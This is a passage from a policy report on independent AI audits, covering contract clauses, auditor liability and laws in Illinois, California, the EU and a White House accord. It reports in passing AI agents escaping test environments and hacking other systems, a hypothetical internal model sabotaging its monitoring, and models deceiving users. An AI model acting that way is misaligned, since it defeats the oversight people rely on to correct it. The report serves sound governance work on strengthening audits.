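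Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is also under an unusual restriction, according to a statement it made that Mowshowitz quotes. It can publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The restriction protects OpenAI from having an engineer's offhand mistake published as the company's position. It also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something awkward but true, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

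Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo has already used it to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026). Apollo would have needed permission to publish that complaint if the contract had made its own terms confidential, but the right to publish it did not get Apollo the access.

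NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. That credit is fair for three of the four partners. The exception is Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, but an auditor that its client might want to buy has a much larger conflict of interest than one hoping for another fee.

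### Clauses for a stronger agreement

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes letting companies correct factual errors but not steer conclusions. It grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited check of a system to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels would help readers because two audits with the same verdict can rest on very different amounts of trust. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. Public reporting would make it harder to narrow the scope quietly, since anyone could see which claims the auditor didn't test.

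A contract can turn these aims into duties, but somebody has to enforce them. Usually only the parties to a contract can sue over it, so a user harmed by a misleading audit can't. The auditor can, but it rarely has a reason to fight its client. Even an unpaid auditor can have reason to avoid a dispute. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 on terms the two haven't yet settled, and a dispute during the pilot could lose it the access it needs. The best clauses therefore take effect without a lawsuit, or can be enforced by someone who doesn't need the company's goodwill.

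#### Samples that the auditor draws

To prevent selective sampling, the contract should require the company to give the auditor a numbered list of all relevant records, from which the auditor draws at random. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the list before a public lottery, and the auditor could use the lottery numbers to select the records. Neither side could then rig the draw, and anyone with the list could repeat it.

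The company could still leave records off the list, so the auditor needs the right to compare the list's total with an independent figure, such as the number of applicants that a hiring tool's customers paid to screen. If the totals don't match, the auditor can refuse to issue a report until they do. Refusing costs much less than suing, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired might accept a sample that the company drew and mention this in a footnote. A regulator or business customer could prevent that by rejecting any report in which the auditor doesn't certify how it drew the sample.

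#### A version freeze

A freeze clause should identify the audited system precisely and forbid the company from changing it without notice. An emergency exception would let the company fix a dangerous flaw at once, provided it logs the change and gives the auditor time to test it. Cryptographic fingerprints can show whether the company has kept to the clause. If the company publishes them, a customer who bought the product because of the audit could check them without relying on the auditor. The customer could claim a refund if the fingerprints didn't match and its own contract promised the audited version.

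The clause should fix the test conditions as well as the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the model's settings, tools, safeguards and budget. It cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A company could therefore make its model look safer by limiting the auditor's tokens, without changing the model itself. An auditor will notice a small budget, but may be reluctant to complain if the company is providing the tokens for free.

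#### Preserving the logs

The contract should require the company to keep records of the audit, and of every change to the system, for a fixed period after publication. Otherwise an auditor who becomes suspicious six months later will have nothing to examine. These records also protect an honest company from false accusations.

Keeping full logs conflicts with the auditor's need to keep its questions secret, because the logs contain them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* asked AI companies whether they logged and kept evaluators' inputs and outputs. One said it would ask the evaluators whether it could keep the records. Another offered to retain nothing on request, where technically feasible, but said this was not always possible before a model's release. An independent custodian could resolve the conflict by holding the full logs while the company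 keeps only their fingerprints and the times of the requests. The custodian could also report missing files, which the auditor might otherwise discover only after the contract had ended, when it was reluctant to reopen the matter.

#### No training on the test

An auditor's questions lose their value if the company trains the next model on them. The contract should ban the company from training on them, tuning safety filters to them, or sharing them with contractors who write training data. The company should still be free to fix any weaknesses the questions reveal.

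Nobody outside the company can watch what goes into its training data, but the auditor can test for a breach. It writes 400 questions, picks 200 at random for this year's audit and keeps the others secret until the next one. If next year's model gets 90% of the old questions right and 70% of the unused ones, the gap of 20 points is about five times its standard error of 3.9 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A genuine repair should improve both scores about equally. (The old questions must not have leaked some other way.)

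Auditors may be more willing to enforce the clause against training on their test questions than any other. Experts need months to write a good set of dangerous-capability questions, and a company that trains on them ruins something the auditor owns. Even then, an auditor might just have the company pay for new questions and not disclose the breach publicly.

#### Limited and visible redactions

The contract should list the permitted grounds for redaction, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The company would have to name a ground for each redaction, and the report would show where each one was made and whether it affected a conclusion. Auditors should be allowed to publish findings about unreleased models in general terms, at least after a delay. For example, readers need to know if an internal model sabotaged its monitoring, but they don't need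 to know the model's name or how it works.

The procedure for settling disagreements matters more than the list of grounds for objecting. Under OpenAI's 2025 approval clause, if the company refuses or doesn't reply, the auditor can't publish and has to go to court. A contract could instead let the auditor publish unless the company names a ground within, say, 30 days. After that, the company would have to seek a court order to stop the report and explain to a judge what needed to stay secret. An auditor that wants repeat work might still accept a weak justification, so someone else should also receive the unredacted text. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, a committee of the board of OpenAI's own foundation receives it, but a regulator would be more independent.

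#### Arbitration

Courts are slow compared with the pace of AI model releases, so an audit contract needs a quicker way to settle disputes about access and redactions. An arbitrator with security clearance from the company could read the disputed passage and rule within a week or two. The company should pay the arbitrator's fees regardless of the outcome, because a small non-profit auditor could not afford many hearings.

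Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. This may work well enough when a cautious lawyer has blocked something the leadership would allow. But everyone who decides belongs to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it, so the process is not arbitration. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists dispute resolution among the protocols for all four assessors.

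Arbitrators may also favor the AI company in the hope of repeat work, since it is likely to use them more often than any single auditor. A standing panel appointed in advance by an outside body would reduce that risk. Rulings should be public, with secrets removed, because arbitration is ordinarily private and companies could otherwise use it as another way to hide audit findings.

#### The right to resign in public

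An auditor should be able to stop work, keep its fee for work done and explain why it left. Apollo did something similar when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor can exercise this right without a legal ruling, and a public resignation just before a launch would worry customers and investors.

An auditor that resigns loses the client, and other developers may hesitate to hire it. Threatening to resign can also have little effect if the company can quickly find a replacement. Auditors could reduce this problem by insisting on common minimum terms, so that a company that drove one away could not get easier conditions from the next. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Contracts should also give a new auditor the right to ask the previous one why it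 left, and should waive confidentiality for the answer.

#### Damages

If a company secretly gives an auditor the wrong model, the auditor may lose only a few weeks of work. The people who relied on the report suffer most of the harm, and they aren't parties to the contract. A clause that only compensates the auditor for its losses would therefore do little to deter the company.

The contract could instead require the company to pay a fixed sum for specified breaches. In the invented example at the start of this report, obstruction was worth $6 million to the company, the chance of exposure was 10%, and the company already stood to lose $30 million if caught. The contract would have to add more than $30 million to that loss to make obstruction unprofitable. Few companies would agree to that voluntarily, and courts in the US and England can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that looks like a punishment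 rather than reasonable protection of the other side's interests. A more realistic clause would set a smaller sum and also require the company to withdraw its public claims about the audit.

An AI company could deposit a penalty with a custodian before the audit starts, and an arbitrator could award it to a research fund if the company cheated. The money should not go to the auditor, who would then profit from accusing its client. The penalty would still depend on the auditor reporting the breach, and having a second firm recheck the audit could make a breach harder for the auditor to ignore.

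### Auditors without a contract

A journalist or academic who tests a system from an ordinary account can publish without asking the company. But the account's terms of service commonly forbid fake profiles, automated data collection, and attempts to get around the system's safeguards, and auditors often need all three. An auditor can't tell whether a hiring site treats men and women differently without creating matching profiles, and can't test a chatbot's safeguards without trying to defeat them. The company can respond by closing the account without a court's approval, as Facebook did to the researchers behind the Ad Observatory.

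In the United States, auditors have also worried about prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access, and companies can also sue under it. Breaking a website's terms of service might count as unauthorized access if those terms define what users may do. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who also led the pymetrics audit, challenged that reading in court because they wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service was not a crime under the Act.

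The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who took a bribe to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can put part of a system off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and it defines security research as a search for security flaws, which would not obviously include a test for racial bias.

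An auditor who tests a public website in good faith now faces only a small risk of prosecution. The larger deterrents are a lawyer's letter, a civil suit for breach of contract and the loss of an account. A university may tell its researchers to stop before the dispute is settled, because defending against even a weak claim costs money and the university gains little from the research.

Safe harbours are meant to remove these risks. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Both are necessary, because a researcher who is protected from lawsuits still can't test a model without an account. The paper found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta offered some legal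 protection for security research, but that Anthropic and Meta reserved the final say over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company that decides this after seeing the findings can withdraw protection from the researchers who need it.

OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, encourages good-faith hackers to find and report flaws in its systems. The company pays for some reports through a bug bounty, and in March 2026 it added a second bounty for AI-specific risks such as hidden instructions that hijack an agent, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. Bounties reward people for finding the problems a company has asked about. A study of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to poorer patients may fall outside the programme, and possibly outside its legal protection too.

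Reporting a flaw to a company can also restrict its publication. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of software vulnerabilities within three business days, and asks the people who report them not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. Software companies usually make this request, and it is reasonable because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Security researchers commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. A deadline matters even more for AI models, because some of their faults, such as a tendency to deceive users, may never be completely fixed. Without a deadline, the company could keep a finding private indefinitely by continuing to work on the problem.

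## Laws on access, obstruction and penalties in AI audits

A developer that dislikes one auditor's contract can look for a more accommodating auditor or go without an audit. Only a law can take away those options. By December 2026, Illinois, California and the European Union had all passed laws that affect AI auditors, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire AI auditors. The American laws focus on the auditor's independence, while the European laws do more to punish companies that obstruct auditors.

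| Question | Illinois | California | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | The largest AI developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | The largest platforms and search engines, yearly | Nobody routinely, but the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models |
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The company | The company | The company | The Commission |
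| What access does the company owe? | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | None | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions | The model, including source code |
| Is obstruction an offence? | Not separately | No, but auditors must report gaps in access | Yes | Yes, if the company refuses access or misleads the Commission |
| Who redacts the report? | The company, even for regulators | The company need not publish the report | The company, for the public version only | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
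| Who enforces the rules? | The attorney general | A state agency, against auditors | The Commission | The Commission |
| What is the company's maximum fine? | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to make them hire an outside auditor, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement follows a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to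 companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act, not whether its models are safe. The Act mainly requires each large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own written rules for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it secures the model's weights, but the company sets the thresholds. A company with lax rules could therefore get a clean report by following them. But the framework is public, so outsiders can see how lax the rules are. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail.

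The company picks the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But as in Gujarat's old system, the company can still replace its auditor after a bad report. The Act doesn't limit how long a company can keep the same auditor, and it doesn't clearly stop the auditor from selling the company other services.

#### What the auditor may see

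Illinois developers must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the Act requires them to publish. "Materials" most naturally means documents. The Act doesn't mention running the model or interviewing staff, so an auditor who wanted to do either would have to argue that the audit required it. That argument would be good if the company's framework promised certain tests and the auditor wanted to repeat them, but the Act doesn't assign anyone to settle such a dispute quickly.

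The company may also impose security rules on the auditor. It can require the auditor to read documents on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act requires redactions to be "necessary" to protect a secret or public safety, but it puts no such limit on these restrictions. Read literally, it lets a company make the auditor read a 300-page risk assessment in a supervised room without taking notes. The auditor would have to describe its methods and certify its results largely from memory.

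A court might well reject that reading. The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which call for auditors to keep working papers. A company with a real security concern could let the auditor take notes and keep them in a locked safe on site.

#### What counts as obstruction

The Act has no separate offence of obstructing an auditor. A company can be liable if it "fails to have a third party perform an independent audit" as the Act requires, and the attorney general could argue that an audit without proper access doesn't qualify. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it probably covers lies to an auditor.

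Selective sampling and model substitution are harder to fit under either provision. A company that hands over 50 genuine incident reports and withholds a 51st has not necessarily made a false statement. The auditor has to describe the kind of information it reviewed, but it can't report that a file is missing if it doesn't know the file exists.

Employees may know about it, and the Act protects some of them. A developer can't punish staff who assess or manage serious safety risks for telling the attorney general that it has broken the Act, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. This protection may raise p, the chance of getting caught, more than the audit itself does. It doesn't cover the auditor's staff, who would be the obvious people to report that the company had restricted their work.

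#### Who redacts

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may cut whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and the auditor has no say in these cuts. The developer must describe and justify each cut as far as those concerns allow.

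If regulators ask for the report, the Act still entitles them only to a redacted version. This seems the worst feature of the law, because the officials who are supposed to judge whether a redaction is justified can't see the redacted text. They may have other ways to get it. The Act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the regulators from public records requests, which suggests that the Illinois General Assembly expected regulators to hold some, perhaps after an investigation. The company has to keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years, so the evidence should still exist.

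### A company at the $500 million threshold

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and only for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those caps are 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue.

Suppose this company is the one in the earlier invented example, for which a good report was worth $5 million and avoiding an honest audit saved another $1 million. If the fine were its only possible loss, it would obstruct the audit even if it was certain to be caught, because $6 million is more than either cap. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from the other losses, L. The table shows how likely exposure has to be to make obstruction unprofitable. For comparison, it also applies the EU's maximum percentages to the same company, treating a euro as a dollar.

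| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of exposure needed if L = 0 | Chance needed if L = $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | Fine can't deter | 55% |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Fine can't deter | 46% |
| EU AI Act | $15 million | 40% | 24% |
| EU Digital Services Act | $30 million | 20% | 15% |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real figures would be higher. But one act of obstruction could break several Illinois rules. If a court counted a false statement, a defective audit and a defective published report as three violations, the maximum would be $7 million. Counting the other losses as well, the necessary chance of exposure would then fall to about 35%.

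The fines might be too small to make a company buy an audit. If a thorough audit cost $2.5 million a year, three years of audits would cost $7.5 million, while skipping them would bring fines of at most $7 million. But a developer that openly ignored the law would face terrible publicity and might lose customers, so a company that wanted to save money would more likely buy a cheap audit.

Because the caps are fixed sums, they matter less as a company grows. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum of 6% of revenue would allow a fine of up to $3 billion for that company. Illinois could fix this by making its fine a share of revenue, though New York City's experience with Local Law 144 suggests it would also need officials who look for violations.

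### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws on September 9, 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a public registry. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Auditors can't assess their own work or take a job that would compromise their independence, although they can accept reasonable pay from the audited company. An audit firm can't assign someone who worked on the audited subject for the company in the past 12 months. The bill originally also banned auditors from joining the company within 12 months after an audit, but the final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so they can start negotiating one as soon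 as it ends.

The most useful provision for detecting obstruction requires the auditor's report to describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". An auditor that leaves out a gap to please a client risks removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general. The auditor could cite that risk in negotiations, telling the client that it must report a refusal. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for ten years, which would help anyone reopening a suspicious audit.

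AB 1405 doesn't require a company to give its auditor any access. If the company refuses to show its records, the auditor must document the refusal, but the report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. A whistleblower inside the audit firm could complain to the agency about the auditor, but the law doesn't allow the agency to fine the company. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of some of the law's requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

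The other law, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The bill's text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), confirms that developers don't need an audit to release or operate a model.

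The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. Its members would have included two people from AI businesses, an academic, a representative of workers and the state's attorney general. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and AI safety groups supported it. The final law has no commission and sets no audit standards itself. It gives the agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for designation, what qualifies them, and when they lose it. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts.

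Changes to the bill also reduced what a developer gains from a good audit report. One early draft would have made certification a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage, and a later one would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that met the identified standards is relevant evidence in court but doesn't decide the case. This is a clear improvement, because a certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been very valuable to a developer and would have given it a much stronger reason to deceive the auditor.

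### The EU's duty not to hamper an audit

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. They choose the auditor but can't use the same firm for more than ten years in a row. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for the next 12. As in Illinois, the fee can't depend on the result.

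The access rules go much further than Illinois's. The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, let it into the premises, and answer its spoken and written questions. It must also refrain from "hampering, unduly influencing or undermining" the audit. This wording covers most ways of spoiling an audit, including ones that involve no false statement. Withholding the 51st incident report would probably count as undermining the audit, as would warning an auditor that it would lose next year's contract if its report were harsh.

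If the auditor can't examine something, its report has to explain why. The company may remove confidential information from the version it publishes, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report, so they can see whether the company removed trade secrets or just embarrassing findings. The Commission can also inspect a platform's premises and demand explanations of its algorithms, which allows it to recheck the auditor's work.

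The Act's weakness is that the company still picks and pays the auditor. A company has no need to obstruct a lenient auditor, whose report would give the Commission little reason to look further. The size and user thresholds also exclude most hiring tools, and many AI developers' products don't count as platforms or search engines.

### Researchers' access and the fine against X

The Digital Services Act also lets outside researchers who have no agreement with a platform apply to a national regulator for its private data. They have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, can store the data securely, and are studying risks to the EU public. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets, and in either case it has to propose another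 way to provide access. The regulator then decides.

That requirement addresses the difficulty of telling a legitimate refusal from a cover-up. A company can't just cite privacy and refuse access, as Facebook did with the Ad Observatory. It has to offer an alternative, and an official it doesn't employ judges the offer.

The Act also gives eligible researchers the right to use data that is publicly visible on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, partly for restricting this access. The Commission found that X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example with automated tools, and that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate advertisement archive.

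The case shows that the EU will punish a company for restricting access even without proof that it was hiding anything. The case took two years from the opening of formal proceedings. A researcher studying an election can't wait that long, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that time. Daily penalties, which the Act allows for continuing breaches, would suit urgent cases better than one large fine at the end.

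### The AI Act's power to evaluate models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a company's documents leave questions open, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

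Evaluation by an expert working for the Commission is the only one of these arrangements in which the company neither picks nor pays the evaluator, so the expert has no reason to worry about losing the developer as a client. However, the power is meant for particular concerns, not yearly check-ups, so a company that behaves well or keeps its problems quiet may never face such an evaluation. When the expert tests a model through an interface, the company could also substitute a different model from the one the public gets. The Commission should therefore use its power to inspect the source code and demand evidence of which version the public gets.

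The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such tests out of the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the EU has the same gap as OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, which bars publication about models that the company uses only internally. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and, by default, to send the state a summary of the resulting risks every three months.

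A voluntary EU code of practice, published in 2025, fills in some details that the AI Act leaves out. Developers that sign it agree to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, and to versions with fewer safeguards, with exceptions for models that are as safe as others already assessed. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and, except in unusual cases, not to delay publication for more than 30 business days. These promises amount to a safe harbour and are close to the clauses that auditors should want in a contract. They have some force because signing helps a developer show that it complies with the Act.

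### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen to persuade AI companies rather than compel them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies announced an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

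The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to do:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
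- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing an engagement letter and then spend two years settling the scope. Four weeks is also very little time to find a new auditor for an advanced AI developer, so companies will probably turn to firms they already know. OpenAI's four embedded assessors might qualify, as might Faculty at Anthropic.

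Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The complaint is correct, because the accord would let a developer hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work. Desai does have a financial interest in the matter, as the head of a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule favouring accredited assessors.

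Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding. A company that missed the deadline would owe no fine, and an auditor denied access could not use the accord to compel it. The promise may still have indirect force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would therefore be taking a legal risk. One that let the deadline pass without making such a claim would probably face only bad publicity and a difficult meeting with the task force.

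The accord probably won't exempt developers from the Illinois audit either. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if the federal measure requires independent audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's.

### An oversight board and regulator-run access

In 2022, Raji and colleagues proposed a national incident reporting system to help decide which algorithms to audit. They also recommended an oversight board to certify auditors and supervise their work. Auditors would get access through a public body, so they wouldn't have to negotiate with the company they were examining.

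Existing laws include partial versions of certification, regulator-run access and incident reporting. California's registry is a weak form of certification, since auditors must submit information about their methods but don't have to pass a test to register. SB 813's designation could become full certification if the agency writes demanding criteria. The EU's procedure for researchers is the closest to regulator-run access, but it applies only to the largest platforms. Illinois requires serious safety incidents to be reported, generally within 72 hours, but doesn't connect this reporting to the audits.

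Illinois's Act makes large developers share the cost of administering the law by paying fees to the state's emergency management agency. The state could collect the auditors' fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. This would remove the Act's worst conflict of interest, and developers would pay about as much as they will now. But the agency would need enough expertise to match auditors with companies, which would be difficult for an office that mostly deals with floods and tornadoes.

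Anthropic has proposed rules that fall between Illinois's and those of Raji and colleagues. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company's June 2026 framework would require developers to engage an independent evaluator, give it access to their most capable models and an unredacted risk report, and provide reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would publish its own review, including its opinion of the developer's redactions. Confidentiality would limit what it could disclose, but it could criticise how the developer behaved during the review.

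The proposal is better than the law Illinois passed on access and publication. Anthropic's support for it seems inconsistent with Reuters' report that the company later sought strict control over what evaluators published, though a company might sincerely support a rule for everyone that it won't adopt alone. Developers would still hire their own evaluators under the proposal, which Raji and colleagues would rightly see as its main defect.

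### Objections on cost, standards and security

Desai warns that smaller developers might not be able to afford audits. Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less. For a company just above that line, a $2.5 million audit would cost 0.5% of revenue. That is a real but modest cost for checking a product that the legislature thinks could kill more than 50 people. Affordability is a bigger problem for hiring tools, whose makers are often small. For them, a fund that charged companies in proportion to their revenue would be better than an exemption, which would leave job applicants unprotected.

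Duplicate audits are harder to justify. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. If several states copy Illinois, a developer could pay several firms to review the same framework. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept equivalent audits where practicable. Illinois recognises only federal equivalents. It should also recognise other states' audits, provided its regulators receive the full report.

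A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit an advanced AI model well. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the right standards were not obvious and would have to be found by building a testing system and learning from it. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". METR's difficulty in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much two honest auditors' results could differ. A legislature that wrote today's tests into law might lock in bad ones, and companies could game a fixed test more easily, as Volkswagen showed with emissions tests.

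This is a good reason not to set a pass mark yet, but not to delay rules on access and obstruction, which don't depend on the choice of test. An auditor needs complete records and the right version of the model whatever it decides to measure. Lawmakers don't need a theory of AI safety to forbid a company to deceive its auditor. Most of what Illinois requires is checking whether a developer followed its own published framework, which is also closer to ordinary auditing than to research.

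Developers object most forcefully on security grounds, and they have a point. Thieves could target an auditor with access to a model's weights or to instructions for defeating its safeguards, or a regulator that keeps unredacted reports. On-site review is a reasonable response to the risk of theft, but it doesn't require banning notes or hiding the auditor's conclusions from the attorney general. Officials could also read the full report on the company's premises, under the same rules as the auditor. If a detail were too dangerous even for that, the company could ask a judge for permission to withhold it, and the judge could read the passage before deciding.

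## Liability for obstruction and failed audits in other industries

Financial and drug regulators have for years punished companies for obstructing auditors and inspectors, and their rules cover conduct that the Illinois Act barely mentions. Courts have spent even longer deciding when an auditor should be liable for a bad report. The two liabilities are separate because a company can deceive even a careful auditor, and an auditor can carelessly pass a company that hid nothing.

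### Lying to a financial auditor

US-listed companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned executives from pressuring or deceiving those firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, implemented the ban in Rule 13b2-2. The rule forbids officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction to "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" an auditor if they know, or should know, that this could make the accounts materially misleading.

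The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) gives the rule a wide reach:

- A failed attempt breaks the rule.
- Carelessness can be enough, although the SEC did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes.
- Customers, suppliers and lawyers can break the rule if they mislead the auditor at an executive's direction.
- The rule can apply before the audit starts, for example if an executive offers a firm the job on condition that it cuts the scope below what auditing standards require.

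The version of the rule in the Federal Register (2003) lists threatening to cancel the audit and trying to remove a partner who objects to the accounts as possible violations. Handing over information late can also be a violation. An older part of the rule, reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation 13b-2*, covers omissions that make an executive's other statements to the auditor misleading. An AI developer that told its auditor it was handing over its incident reports, but left one out, would probably break a similar rule.

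One recent case involved Kubient, which sold AI software that was supposed to detect advertising fraud. According to CFO Dive, the SEC alleged that its chief executive, Paul Roberts, fabricated reports of successful tests that nobody had performed. The reports let Kubient record $1.3 million in revenue, more than 90% of its total when it went public, according to *Key Takeaways from SEC Fraud Charges* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). The SEC charged Roberts, along with the finance chief and the head of the board's audit committee, with lying to the auditors. The case against the other two rested largely on their failure to act after an employee raised concerns. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

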